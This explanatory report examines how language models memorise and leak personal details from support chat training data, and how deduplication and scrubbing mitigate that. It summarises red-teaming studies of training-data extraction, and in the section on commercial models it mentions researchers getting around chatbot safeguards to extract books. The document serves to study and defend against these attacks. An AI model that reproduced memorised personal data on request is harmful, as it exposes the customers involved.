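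Some email addresses, such as a large company's help address, are so common that a model writes them in almost any context. To exclude these, Maricato repeated the test with unrelated text in front and counted a document only if the model produced the detail after the document's own text but not after the unrelated text. By that measure, Pythia-6.9B reproduced the exact detail from 83 documents, or 16.6 percent. The rate was 21.3 percent for email addresses and 9.5 percent for phone numbers. Without the control, the email rate would have been 26.7 percent.

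The recovery rate rose with model size, from 5.6 percent for a model with 410 million weights to 16.6 percent for one with 6.9 billion. For the largest model, the rate was 35.8 percent for documents in which code, markup or configuration files preceded the personal detail, and 12.1 percent for those with ordinary prose. Support chats are more like prose, though an automatic message that a company pastes into thousands of tickets is somewhat repetitive, like code.

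These were web documents from a model's pretraining data, and some may have appeared there many times. A support transcript is usually unique, which lowers the risk. But it would belong to a much smaller training set, and *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) found that models memorize the same inserted text better when the surrounding corpus is smaller.

#### Surrounding text and exact wording

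Wei and colleagues put made-up biographies into the pretraining data of models with one billion and eight billion weights. When a biography appeared 16 times in training and the attacker knew all but one fact in it, the eight-billion-weight model revealed the missing fact almost every time. Attacks succeeded considerably less often when the attacker had only the name. Some facts, including occupations and email addresses, also leaked differently from others in the same biography, so finding no leaked names doesn't rule out leaked email addresses.

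They also inserted chats under random usernames, in which each speaker had an assigned personality and background. These chats are closer to the father's dialysis than an account code is, because the sensitive fact is in the content of the conversation. When the attacker had a username and ten descriptions to choose from, the models did little better than chance at finding the match. In the reverse test, with one description and ten usernames, the best result was 34 percent, compared with 10 percent by chance, on chats that appeared 64 times. Connecting a person to facts scattered through a conversation seems much harder than completing a phone number, but it isn't impossible.

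Extraction also depends on the exact wording of the prompt. In *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026) translated the English text that came before email addresses, phone numbers and Twitter handles into Italian, Spanish, French and German. Models still produced some of the details when given the translations. Success fell sharply when the researchers reworded the text, even in English. A thief with a faithful translation of Haskell's transcript would probably have more success than someone who remembered roughly what she had written.

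This seems to conflict with the results from the medical chats, where knowing the usual format helped about as much as having the redacted conversation. The training data may explain the difference. Web pages vary too much for a vague prompt to resemble any particular page, while fine-tuning conversations are so alike that a generic opening resembles the target's.

### Why average scores hide harm to a few people

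Researchers usually summarize how well a membership inference attack works with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen training record gets a higher score than a randomly chosen record from outside the training set. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

Maricato's average scores for the Pythia models gave almost no evidence that a model's output reveals which documents it was trained on. On a benchmark whose training and outside documents came from the same source, a classifier that used only the words in each document, without querying the model, reached an AUC of 0.65. Adding information from the model's output raised the AUC by at most 0.016, with a confidence interval of −0.021 to 0.046. An auditor who read only that result might conclude that Pythia was safe, although its largest version had reproduced the details of 83 documents.

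On another popular benchmark, the classifier that ignored the model reached an AUC of 0.97. The training documents described older events than the others, so the classifier could identify them from their text alone. A high AUC can therefore be as misleading as a low one if the two sets of records differ in ways unrelated to the model.

A low average can hide severe leaks. Suppose a support bot trains on the chats of a million customers. An attack might give 1 percent of them a higher score than everyone outside the training set, but do no better than chance on the other 99 percent.

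AUC = 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505

The attacker could identify 10,000 customers with near certainty, even though that score looks like chance. Averaging makes a large harm to a few people look like a negligible harm to everyone.

Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, measured the risk to individual patients from attacks on models that make diagnoses from images, heart recordings and health records. They trained 200 models on random groups of patients for each of seven datasets so that they could calculate a separate AUC for each patient. On average, the attacks were close to guessing, but they succeeded almost every time on a small group of patients. On a dataset of skin images, about one in ten patients had an AUC of 0.95 or higher with the largest model, and none did with the smallest.

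The most exposed patients often belonged to groups with few members in the training data. In emergency department records, patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance program for people with low incomes, were more than twice as common among the most vulnerable 1 percent of records as in the whole dataset. Knolle and colleagues studied classifiers rather than language models, and they leave open whether extraction follows the same pattern. That pattern would be consistent with Feldman's argument that models have to memorize rare cases. At the broadband company, the most exposed customers might be the few who write in Polish or have an unusual fault.

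How much membership inference matters depends on what being in the training set reveals about a person. Learning that a customer's chat helped train a broadband provider's bot shows only that she once contacted the provider, but learning that her chat helped train an addiction helpline's bot would expose something she might want to hide. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) argues that the attack is a real privacy threat only when its precision is very high and the data meets conditions that rarely hold. For instance, if the training set includes only some of the people it could have covered, a person can plausibly deny that an inference is about them.

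The review is right that membership inference is a poor measure of harm for most support logs. Maricato's count is more useful to a company auditing its own bot because it gives the number of people whose details were recovered. The company could report it separately for different customer groups, so that the average doesn't hide a high rate in a small group.

### Commercial models

Extraction of training data from large language models became a prominent concern in 2021, when Carlini and colleagues recovered exact passages of training text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. In 2023, researchers mostly from Google DeepMind got ChatGPT to reproduce training data with a strange, repetitive prompt. The output included the email signature of a real company founder, according to 404 Media's *Google Researchers’ Attack Prompts ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data*. Schneier (2023), in *Extracting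 GPT’s Training Data*, quotes the researchers' finding that in their strongest test, over 5 percent of the output was copied exactly from the training data in passages at least 50 tokens long.

In the more recent *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover novels from four commercial chatbots in August and September 2025. They recovered nearly all of one famous novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 4 percent of it from GPT-4.1, with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 in between. Most of their attempts on other books recovered a tenth of the text or less. They had to get around safeguards in Claude and GPT-4.1, but the other two models complied with a direct request. Newer models have since replaced all four.

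These results show that the safeguards on commercial chatbots don't reliably stop them from reproducing memorized text. They are weak evidence about Haskell's chat, because a famous novel appears online in many copies and fragments, while her chat exists in one company's log. Outsiders can't run Maricato's test on a commercial chatbot, because they don't know which conversations its developer trained on. Furukawa and Oprea could measure the leak from Gemini 2.5 Flash only because they had supplied the fine-tuning data.

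### Documented leaks

Very few confirmed cases exist of a deployed chatbot revealing personal details it memorized from customer conversations. The closest is Iruda, but it replied with messages from a database, so its users didn't need to extract anything from the model's weights.

Chatbots do give out private contact details, but the source is often unclear. The OECD's *Meta AI Chatbot on WhatsApp Leaks Private Phone Number in Privacy Breach* (2025) reports that in June 2025 Meta's assistant gave a user a private individual's phone number as the contact for a train company. *Dear Chatbots* (Sherman, 2026) cites a test by the technology site Futurism in which Grok gave correct current home addresses for at least 10 of 33 people who weren't public figures. Novak, a Gizmodo journalist, got a personal phone number and an old address from ChatGPT in 2026, while Grok, Claude and Perplexity refused.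 Such answers can come from a web search, pages published by companies that sell personal data, or the model's weights. None of the three reports shows that a chatbot had memorized the details from someone's conversation.

In January 2024, a ChatGPT user found other people's conversations in his history, including usernames and passwords that, according to The Decoder, seemed to come from a support system for employees of a prescription drug portal. It looked like a leak of support conversations, but OpenAI told Ars Technica that someone had taken over the user's account and logged in from Sri Lanka (*OpenAI says mysterious chat histories resulted from account takeover*, 2024). If that is correct, the model did not reveal any of this data.

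The lack of confirmed cases isn't strong evidence that models don't leak customers' personal data. If a support bot gave a stranger a customer's email address, the stranger would probably take it for a mistake, and the customer would never hear about it. The company could trace the address to training only if it had kept a record of the chats it used.

Stored logs leak in more ordinary ways, and these cases are much better documented. In October 2026, the security publication Cybernews found that the AI service 302.ai had exposed 17.6 million files in online storage. *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that the files included more than 144,000 chat logs with personal information, and it also mentions customer support logs about sex dolls. *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the files also contained business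 documents. Nobody confirmed that criminals had copied the files.

Chats can also become public without a breach when people share them. *Chatbot Confessions* found privacy risks in 8,131 publicly shared conversations, about 8 percent of those examined. Health details appeared in 3 percent of the risky conversations, and access tokens or other login data in another 3 percent. In longer conversations, 60 percent of the private disclosures came in the last quarter of the conversation, perhaps because people become less careful as they go on.

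*Position* (2025) argues that privacy research has concentrated almost entirely on memorized training data, only one of the five kinds of incident it identifies. Others include breaches at the provider and AI agents that pass on what they read. Furukawa and Oprea's attacker needed a name, access to token probabilities and 50 guesses to find about one email address in six, and almost never found a date of birth. But someone who copied the broadband company's raw log would get Haskell's email address, her account code and the news about her father in one step.

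## Removing duplicate text before training

Several of the experiments above found that models memorize repeated text more strongly, so a company can try to protect customers by removing repeats before training, a step called deduplication. Developers of large models already deduplicate web text, partly because it saves computing time. Support logs also contain many repeats, such as greetings, security questions, confirmation messages and tickets that software copies from one queue to another.

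### What counts as a duplicate

Many developers still use the two methods that Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) described in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*. One of them, exact matching, finds any run of at least 50 tokens that occurs word for word in more than one document and cuts it from the extra documents, leaving the rest of their text alone. Comparing every pair of documents would take far too long, so the software joins the dataset into one long string and sorts every position in it alphabetically by the text that follows. Identical passages end up next to each other in the sorted list and can be found in a single pass.

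Near-duplicate matching compares whole documents and drops whole documents. The software breaks each one into overlapping runs of five tokens and measures how many runs a pair has in common:

overlap = runs found in both documents ÷ runs found in either

A technique called MinHash avoids calculating the overlap between every pair of documents by reducing each document to 9,000 numbers. If two documents have an overlap of s, they match on any one of these numbers with probability s. The software divides the numbers into 450 groups of 20 and flags a pair if the documents match on all 20 numbers in at least one group.

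Pr[flagged] = 1 − (1 − s^20)^450

| Overlap between two documents | Chance that the software flags them |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.04% |
| 0.6 | 1.6% |
| 0.7 | 30% |
| 0.8 | 99.5% |

Lee and colleagues counted a flagged pair as duplicates only if editing less than a fifth of one document's tokens would turn it into the other.

### Less copied text at no cost in quality

Lee and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion weights on C4, a collection of 360 million web documents. One 61-word sentence about wedding decorations occurred in it more than 60,000 times. They trained one model on the original dataset and one on each deduplicated version, then had each model write 100,000 texts without a prompt. The table gives the share of generated tokens that belonged to a passage of at least 50 tokens copied from the training data.

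| Training data | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.93% | 1.57% |
| Near-duplicate documents removed | 0.19% | 0.26% |
| Exact 50-token repeats removed | 0.14% | 0.17% |

Copying fell roughly tenfold, and the models trained on deduplicated text predicted new text at least as well as the original model. They did worse only on test passages that also occurred in the training data, where the original model had an advantage because it had memorized them.

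Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) found in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* that a passage occurring ten times in the training data appeared in a model's output about 1,000 times more often than a passage occurring once, which explains why removing repeats has such a large effect. They also had two of Lee and colleagues' models generate a million texts each. The model trained on the original C4 reproduced 1,427,212 different 400-character passages from the training data, while the one trained on C4 without exact repeats reproduced 68,090, about a twentieth as many.

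Both studies counted long passages, which the filters are designed to remove. An email address is perhaps eight tokens long, so a model could copy far fewer long passages and still reveal as many addresses.

### Addresses and phone numbers after deduplication

Maricato tested this with the 500 documents described in the previous section. Pythia-2.8B comes in two versions, one trained on the full Pile and one trained on the Pile after its developers had removed near-duplicates. The standard model reproduced the email address or phone number from 12.8 percent of the documents, and the deduplicated model from 14.0 percent. These figures exclude details that the models write in any context. With those details included, 77 documents leaked from both models, 9 from only the standard one and 13 from only the deduplicated one, a difference small enough that chance could easily produce it.

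The comparison has a flaw that favors the standard model. Deduplication shrank the Pile from about 300 billion tokens to 207 billion, but the developers trained both models on about 300 billion tokens, so the deduplicated model went through its data about one and a half times. In a small model that Kandpal and colleagues tested, doubling the passes roughly tripled the copied output. At that rate, the extra half pass would nearly double the copied output, which could hide a real benefit from deduplication. A test on 500 documents would also miss a drop of a few percentage points, and Pythia's developers had found that their deduplicated models memorize slightly less overall. Even so, a twentyfold drop in leaked addresses would have shown up. Removing near-duplicate documents probably reduces leaks of short personal details much less than it reduces copying of long passages.

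### Copies that differ by a few words

Repeated passages reinforce each other even when they aren't identical. In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) inserted invented 100-token passages, along with altered copies of each, into a set of books and continued training four small open models on the books. They then used membership inference to measure how well the models had memorized each passage, and worked out how many exact copies would have had the same effect as the altered ones.

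A copy with 10 of its 100 tokens replaced contributed 60% to 65% as much to memorization as an exact copy, depending on the model. With half the tokens replaced, it still contributed 13% to 19% as much. In one model, a copy with a random token added after every 20 tokens contributed 83% as much, although a filter that looks for 50 matching tokens in a row would not remove it. Paraphrases written by other language models contributed only 13% to 34% as much, and those that kept more of the original wording contributed more. Memorization seems to depend much more on shared words than on shared meaning.

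Inexact copies are common in real data. Shilov and colleagues searched SlimPajama, a web dataset whose makers had already removed near-duplicate documents, for copies of passages that each occurred about 1,000 times. Each passage had roughly 4,000 more copies that differed by 14 edits or fewer. They estimated that removing exact 50-token repeats would still leave about 2,500 copies within 20 edits of each passage. They scanned only 5 percent of the dataset and chose heavily repeated passages, so an ordinary passage would have far fewer. Some of the inexact copies came from Wikipedia articles on French communes, which follow a template and change little except the name. A support desk's confirmation messages also follow a template, with a new date and address in each.

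Near copies can also mislead an audit. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) describes a test in which researchers removed every group of news articles with an overlap of 0.8 or more and fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B again. They set their attack to wrongly identify 5 percent of unrelated outside articles as training data. It wrongly identified 92 to 99 percent of the articles that were not in the training set but had a less similar relative there. If the broadband company left one of Haskell's chats out of training but used another that resembled it, an auditor might conclude that it had trained on both.

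### Five chats from one customer

Suppose a customer named Teodora Haskell contacts her broadband company five times in two years about slow speeds, a bill, a broken router, an engineer's visit and a new contract. Each time, the agent pastes in the same 60-token security message, and she replies with her name, teodora.haskell@example.com and the digits 7316.

Exact matching finds the security message and removes it from all but one of the chats in the log. It leaves her email address because the address is too short and the words around it differ each time. Near-duplicate matching doesn't remove the address either. If two of her chats contain 400 different five-token runs each and share 100 of them because of the agents' scripts, their overlap is 100 ÷ 700, or 0.14. By the formula above, the software has practically no chance of flagging them. Deduplication therefore removes a harmless script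 but leaves her address and account code in the dataset five times each. If the company reports the smaller dataset to a regulator as data minimization, the regulator should ask how much of the deleted text was personal data.

It is uncertain how much the five repeats add to her risk. *On the Privacy of LLMs* groups the Enron email addresses by how often each occurred in the Pile and gives the share of each group that at least one of its 63 attack runs recovered.

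| Times the address occurred | Addresses recovered |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% |
| 2–3 | 0.3% |
| 4–5 | 0.3% |
| 6–13 | 0.7% |
| 14–49 | 2.5% |
| 50 or more | 26.9% |

Phone numbers followed a similar pattern, rising from 1.4 percent to 26.3 percent. An address in an email signature can easily occur 50 times, because every message and every quoted reply repeats it. Furukawa and Oprea found no consistent link between repetition and recovery in fine-tuning data where each invented person appeared in about 2.6 conversations on average and every detail occurred fewer than ten times. The steep rise between one and five copies in Al Sahili and colleagues' experiment came from repeating whole emails, which text matching would have caught.

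For a customer like Haskell, five different chats are probably not much worse than one. Support agents' names and direct phone numbers are also personal data, and they are more likely to be the most repeated details in a support log because they may appear at the bottom of thousands of messages.

### Matching on identifiers

A company can instead search for repeated identifiers, regardless of the surrounding text. The simplest rule is to keep only one chat per email address, but this discards chats from customers who write repeatedly, and these customers often have the problems a bot most needs to learn about.

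Joshi and Smith (2025) propose a gentler method in *Randomized Masked Finetuning*. They keep the first occurrence of each address and replace every later one with an invented address that has the same form and one part of the original, so kay.mann@enron.com might become bob.mann@yahoo.org. They tested this by fine-tuning GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, on 10,000 Enron emails that contained 24,480 different addresses, one of them 879 times. For comparison, they trained on a version of the emails that dropped headers with repeated addresses but kept the messages.

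They then gave each model 16,000 snippets of ordinary web text to continue and counted the real addresses in the output. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts new text, so lower is better. The figures are averages over 30 points during training.

| Training data | Real addresses recovered | Perplexity on new Enron emails |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.308% (about 75) | 6.43 |
| Headers with repeated addresses removed | 0.084% (about 21) | 7.96 |
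| Repeated addresses replaced at random | 0.049% (about 12) | 6.80 |

Random replacement led to the fewest recovered addresses and raised perplexity by 5.7 percent, compared with 23.9 percent for removing headers. Part of that gap may come from the test set, which had only 100 emails. If those emails still had their headers, the model trained without headers was at a disadvantage. Removing headers gave better perplexity than random replacement on Wikipedia articles and web pages. A support bot mostly handles text that resembles its training data, so the Enron result is more relevant to the broadband company.

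The attack was also weak. Joshi and Smith didn't prompt the models with a person's name or with the text that came before an address, so they didn't test how well the one real copy of each address would withstand a targeted attack. They keep that copy so the address is available for later uses, but a bot that rebooks visits doesn't need any of those uses. Under data minimization, the company would struggle to justify keeping Haskell's real address in her first chat when the other four don't contain it.

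The method needs two changes before it suits support chats. Joshi and Smith replace each occurrence separately, so Haskell's message might contain one invented address and the agent's reply another. The model would then learn to write an address it can't copy from her message, the condition in which OpenAI's researchers measured strong memorization. Using the same replacement throughout a chat avoids this. The invented addresses also use popular domains, so some may belong to real people. The company could use a domain reserved for examples instead.

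Account codes are harder to match than addresses. With a million customers and 10,000 possible codes, about a hundred customers share each code, and the same digits also appear in order numbers and prices. The company would have to link each code to an account before it could count repeats. It would also need an index of every customer's identifiers, which it should delete after use because the index would be worth stealing.

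Limiting how much text each person contributes helps protect details that no search finds. *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023) studied attackers who try to learn whether any of a person's writing was used for fine-tuning. They need only a few samples of that person's writing, which don't have to come from the training set. People who supplied a large share of the data were among the easiest to detect. Removing each person's duplicates and capping their contributions reduced the risk but didn't eliminate it. A cap would most benefit someone like a shop owner with 300 chats about a failing connection.

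### The price of deduplication and details that occur once

Deduplication takes little time or computing power. Lee and colleagues' software runs on ordinary processors in time proportional to the size of the dataset, and training on the smaller dataset then takes less compute. Joshi and Smith needed about 15 minutes to replace the repeated addresses in their 10,000 emails.

The larger drawback is that deduplication deletes useful text. A broadband company may want its bot to recite a cancellation notice word for word, but deduplication removes the repetition that would teach it to do so. Cutting a passage out of the middle of a chat can also delete a question and leave the customer's answer. Shilov and colleagues point out that a shorter threshold, such as 20 tokens, would catch more near copies but delete more useful text.

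Deduplication also shrinks the training set, which can weaken privacy. Wei and colleagues recommend diluting sensitive data in a larger corpus and placing it early in training, because their models could forget details that didn't recur. The broadband company could dilute its chats with public text, but adding more customers' conversations would conflict with data minimization. Early placement isn't always safer, since OpenAI's researchers found it riskier when the learning rate decayed during fine-tuning.

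Deduplication does not remove a detail that occurs only once, and Al Sahili and colleagues found that models can leak those details too. Haskell mentions her father's dialysis in only one of her five chats, so none of the methods described here would remove it. Lee and colleagues write that deduplication is not enough for bank passwords and medical records, which should never be in training data.

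## Removing or replacing personal details before training

If a detail occurs only once, a company has to find it in that one transcript to keep it out of training. Companies usually try to do this by scrubbing, in which software detects the personal details in each transcript, labels them by type, and then deletes, masks or replaces them before training starts.

### Detecting and labeling

Two common tools for masking personal details are Microsoft's Presidio and OpenAI's Privacy Filter, which anyone can download. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) lists support transcripts among the filter's intended uses. The filter calculates the probability that each token is ordinary text and the probability that it belongs to each of eight types of personal detail. A second step picks the most plausible labeling of the whole sequence, so the filter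 is less likely to mask only half of an email address.

| Detail in Haskell's chat | Privacy Filter's type | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Teodora Haskell | Private person | Found |
| teodora.haskell@example.com | Private email | Found |
| 7316 | Secret or account number | Depends on the words around it |
| Thursday, Monday | Private date, but only if it identifies someone | Probably left in |
| Her father's dialysis | None | Left in |

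In de Bourcy and colleagues' tests on invented sentences, the filter found 71 percent of passwords and similar secrets when a phrase naming the type came just before the value, but only 36 percent when the value stood alone. The agent asked for Haskell's code one message before it appeared, so a company that filters the whole conversation at once keeps that clue, while one that filters each message separately gives the filter only "7316". Phone transcripts are harder still, because speech recognition may write the code as "seven three one six". The filter found 67 percent of details whose digits were spelled out as words.

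None of the eight types covers health or family. De Bourcy and colleagues trained the filter to focus on identifiers and often to keep context that isn't closely tied to a person, so the father's illness stays in the transcript even when the filter works as intended. A company could fine-tune the filter to recognize health details, but existing benchmarks wouldn't reliably show whether it protects relatives. SPY, a collection of invented medical and legal questions, counts only details about the person asking, so a filter loses points for masking a relative's name.

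Recall is the share of personal details that a filter finds, and precision is the share of its finds that are personal details. De Bourcy and colleagues measured 98 percent recall and 94 percent precision on a large multilingual benchmark, while Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, measured 84 and 46 percent on English customer support text. At those lower rates, filtering a million transcripts with three personal details each would leave about 480,000 details in place, and more than half of what the filter removed would be harmless text. The filter handled email addresses and phone numbers well but names and street addresses badly. Uppala counted a detail as found only if the filter marked its exact start and end, so some of the failures are probably names that it masked along with a neighboring word.

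The filter also protects some customers less than others, depending on their language. When a clue came before the detail, it found 96 percent of details in English and roughly 72 to 82 percent in eleven other languages, including Russian, Turkish and Hindi. De Bourcy and colleagues didn't report a result for Polish. If the filter performs as it does in Russian, it will miss more details from the broadband company's few Polish-speaking customers than from its English-speaking ones.

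The company would benefit from labeling some of its own chats, which it could use to fine-tune its filter and to measure how much the filter misses. In Uppala's tests, an older language model fine-tuned on 100 labeled examples beat the unadapted Privacy Filter on French, German and Spanish support text, though Uppala scored the older model more leniently, counting any overlap with the right passage as correct.

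### Deleting, masking or replacing

Once the software has labeled the name and email address, the company decides what to put in their place. The agent's reply to Haskell could end up in any of these forms:

| Choice | The reply after scrubbing |
|---|---|
| Delete | Thanks, . I hope your father's treatment goes well. A confirmation is on its way to . |
| Mask | Thanks, [redacted]. I hope your father's treatment goes well. A confirmation is on its way to [redacted]. |
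| Mask by type | Thanks, [name]. I hope your father's treatment goes well. A confirmation is on its way to [email]. |
| Replace | Thanks, Marta. I hope your father's treatment goes well. A confirmation is on its way to marta.ellwood@example.com. |

The father's treatment remains in all four. Deletion also leaves broken sentences, which the model learns to write. In *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023) replaced every type of personal detail with the same mask, which hides the most but makes the text less useful. They warn that if the same pseudonym always stands for the same person, an attacker can collect everything said under it and work out who the person is. The broadband company should therefore give Haskell a different invented name in each of her five chats.

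Invented values also help when the filter misses a detail. In a transcript full of placeholders, any remaining name is obviously real, but if the filter replaced the others with plausible names, a reader can't easily tell which ones it missed.

Furukawa and Oprea tested how placeholders affect the finished model. They ran Presidio over their medical and legal chats, replaced each personal detail with a placeholder for its type, and fine-tuned the same model on the scrubbed text.

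| Measure | Medical, original | Medical, scrubbed | Legal, original | Legal, scrubbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on new replies (lower is better) | 2.37 | 2.47 | 2.25 | 2.37 |
| Similarity in meaning to the reference reply (higher is better) | 0.720 | 0.716 | 0.746 | 0.735 |
| Usable replies on tasks that need personal details | 100% | 64.3% | 100% | 84.8% |

The general quality of models trained on scrubbed data barely changed, but they often failed at tasks such as editing a customer's email or naming a nearby clinic from a list in the prompt. They wrote placeholders instead of the names given in the prompt. Some placeholders had the wrong type, so a hospital might be labeled as a person or a date.

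Furukawa and Oprea counted a reply as usable if it contained no placeholders. A model that had never trained on placeholders would pass that test almost automatically, even if it named the wrong clinic, so the 100 percent scores are weak evidence of quality. The drop is still a problem for a support bot, but it comes more from the placeholders than from scrubbing itself. A bot trained on invented names would learn to copy whatever name the customer gives, and would probably do better on these tasks. Furukawa and Oprea didn't test invented names or report whether their attack still worked on the scrubbed models.

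In tests, Presidio found every email address but labeled only 53 percent of locations correctly and left 38 percent of them unmasked. Only 13 percent of the items it masked as dates were dates. The rest included medication quantities and ZIP codes, and in a broadband company's log they could well include prices and router model numbers. The reported error rates for the medical and legal chats match in all but one figure, which is odd for such different text, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

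### Masking only one side of a conversation

Canary experiments by Schwarzschild and colleagues suggest that scrubbing a detail from the customer's message but not from the reply can increase memorization. A company could cause this by scrubbing only customers' messages, assuming that agents don't reveal anything private.

A filter that processes both sides can also mask a detail in the message but miss it in the reply. If it finds 84 percent of details, as in Uppala's support text, and its errors on the two sides are independent, the chance of this for a detail that appears once on each side is 0.84 × 0.16, or about 13 percent. The real figure should be much lower for email addresses, which filters rarely miss, and may be higher for street addresses.

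The company can largely prevent this with a second pass. When the filter finds a detail in a chat, the software searches the rest of the chat for the same text and treats every copy the same way. This would still miss variants, such as a nickname or a code that one side spelled out in words.

### How much scrubbing protects

Lukas and colleagues ran the best-known early test of scrubbing. They fine-tuned GPT-2 models on court cases, company emails and reviews of healthcare facilities, with and without scrubbing 21 types of detail. For the large model trained on court cases, the results were:

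| Attack | Original text | Scrubbed text |
|---|---|---|
| Share of personal details found by generating text freely | 23% | 0% |
| Names recovered from the sentence around them | 18% | 0% |
| Right detail picked from 100 candidates | 70% | 1% |
| Detecting that a sentence was in the training data (AUC) | 0.96 | 0.82 |

The zeros are unreliable because Lukas and colleagues used the same software to scrub the text and to recognize personal details in the models' output, so a name it missed in the training text was likely to be missed in the output too. They acknowledge this and cite tests in which such software found 84 to 93 percent of details after training on labeled examples and 77 percent without that training. They conclude that scrubbing can't fully prevent leaks.

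Scrubbing reduced quality moderately, raising perplexity from 9 to 16. The unscrubbed model's perplexity was 14 once the researchers masked the personal details it generated, so much of the rise comes from the model no longer predicting names.

Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*, found that scrubbing with Privacy Filter gave almost no protection. They created 5,000 invented patient records and added 100 canary records, each with a made-up drug name as its secret and each appearing between 1 and 64 times. After scrubbing the records, they fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, on them. The average exposure of the drug names was 12.16 bits out of a possible 12.62, compared with 12.22 bits without scrubbing.

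The two studies disagree because they measured different things. Lukas and colleagues counted details of the types that their software removes. Privacy Filter, the software in Zhao and colleagues' study, removes eight types of detail, and drug names aren't among them. In the one scrubbed record that Zhao and colleagues print, it removed the patient's name, address and social security number but left her age, her long list of diagnoses and her date of birth, even though private dates are one of the eight types.

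The father's dialysis is at risk in the same way as the drug names, though the average overstates that risk because many canaries appeared dozens of times. When a drug name appeared in only one training record, the Qwen model trained on unscrubbed text wrote it 16 percent of the time when given the record up to that point, and the model trained on scrubbed text wrote it 7 percent of the time. OpenAI's larger gpt-oss-20b, trained on unscrubbed text, wrote it about once in 37,000 tries. An attacker would also need the rest of Haskell's chat to try this.

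### Identifying people from what remains

Someone who has the scrubbed transcript can learn a lot from it without extracting anything from a model. Lukas and colleagues cite an estimate that gender, date of birth and postal code together identify between 63 and 87 percent of people in the United States. The record that Zhao and colleagues print still contains two of these three details.

Language models have made this kind of inference easy. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab et al., 2024) showed that models can infer personal attributes from hints in a text that contains no direct identifiers. From Haskell's scrubbed chat, a model could infer that the customer has a living parent with kidney failure, probably helps care for him, and had an engineer's visit booked for a particular Thursday. A mention of a local hospital or a fault in the village would further narrow down who the customer is.

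By 2026, researchers were moving from inferring people's attributes to identifying them by name. Several groups used the same 1,250 interviews, which Anthropic had conducted with professionals about their use of AI and published with some details redacted. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) describes a simple attack on the 125 interviews with scientists. A language model with web search compared the projects described in the interviews with published papers, and could often find the matching paper and so narrow down who the scientist was. The interview script for one group of participants included the promise that "anything you share won't be personally attributed to you".

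*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) reports six confirmed identifications from these interviews, although names, advisers and publication titles had been removed. The identifications relied on technical descriptions, working habits and hints about the person's role. Concurrent work also confirmed six, but neither group disclosed the identities, so nobody can tell whether they were the same people. *AgentDoxx* (2026) covers all 1,250 interviews and reports that a first pass found a candidate with high or very high confidence for 124 of them, or 9.9 percent. These candidates were unconfirmed, and the researchers then repeated the search and kept only people who turned up consistently.

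Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) showed in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* that the attack can work at scale. Their system links two collections of pseudonymous text, such as a person's posts on two different sites. A language model extracts identity clues from each person's writing, a search finds people with similar clues in the other collection, and a model then compares the best candidates to rule out false matches. Their agent, when given web access, also identified users of the technology forum Hacker News and participants in the Anthropic interviews with high precision.

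Support customers are harder to identify than scientists. A scientist's project usually leads to a paper with the scientist's name on it, but very few customers write publicly about rescheduling an engineer's visit. Haskell would be at risk mainly if she had posted about the same week online, or if the reader already knew her, since a neighbor or colleague might recognize her from the dialysis and the date. These attacks also require the transcript, so they matter most for copies that a company shares with reviewers or vendors, or publishes for research.

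*LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) describes a defense called AURA, in which an AI agent tries to identify the speaker from the transcript and records which details helped. Another model then rewrites those details repeatedly. In Haskell's chat, "my father has started dialysis" might become "I have a family commitment", which would remove almost nothing useful to a rebooking bot. Running an agent on each of a million chats would be expensive, but a company could run it on a sample to learn which kinds of detail its ordinary filter misses.

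### Why text without names can be personal data

Removing a name doesn't by itself take a text outside the GDPR, because the remaining details can together identify the person. Under Recital 26, whether someone is identifiable depends on the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify them, considering the cost, the time and the available technology. Text that was anonymous a few years ago may therefore count as personal data today if a language model can do in minutes a search that once took an investigator hours.

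The broadband company can identify Haskell without any AI. As long as it holds the raw log, it can match the scrubbed chat to the original by its wording. Even after it deletes the log, its booking system may show only one customer who moved a visit from that Thursday to that Monday. The scrubbed transcript is therefore still personal data for the company, and purpose limitation and the restrictions on health data still apply to it.

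The answer may differ for a vendor that receives only the scrubbed copy. In EDPS v SRB, the Court of Justice judged the duty to inform people from the company's own position, but it also accepted that pseudonymized data may not be personal data for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify anyone. A vendor relying on this would need to show that the remaining clues don't identify people, which the 2026 attacks make harder.

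De Bourcy and colleagues describe Privacy Filter as an aid to data minimization, "not an anonymization" guarantee. That description fits scrubbing in general. Scrubbing leaves less personal detail in the training set, which the law requires anyway, but a company still has to determine whether it may train on the chats.

### Synthetic transcripts

A company can also train on synthetic transcripts, which a language model writes from the real ones. Most directly, the model can rewrite each chat. It might change the customer's name to Marta Ellwood and her reason for not being home on Tuesday to a school meeting, while the agent still offers another day. The model can also summarize the chat and expand the summary into a new chat, or the company can train a generator on the whole log and have it write chats that don't correspond to any particular customer.

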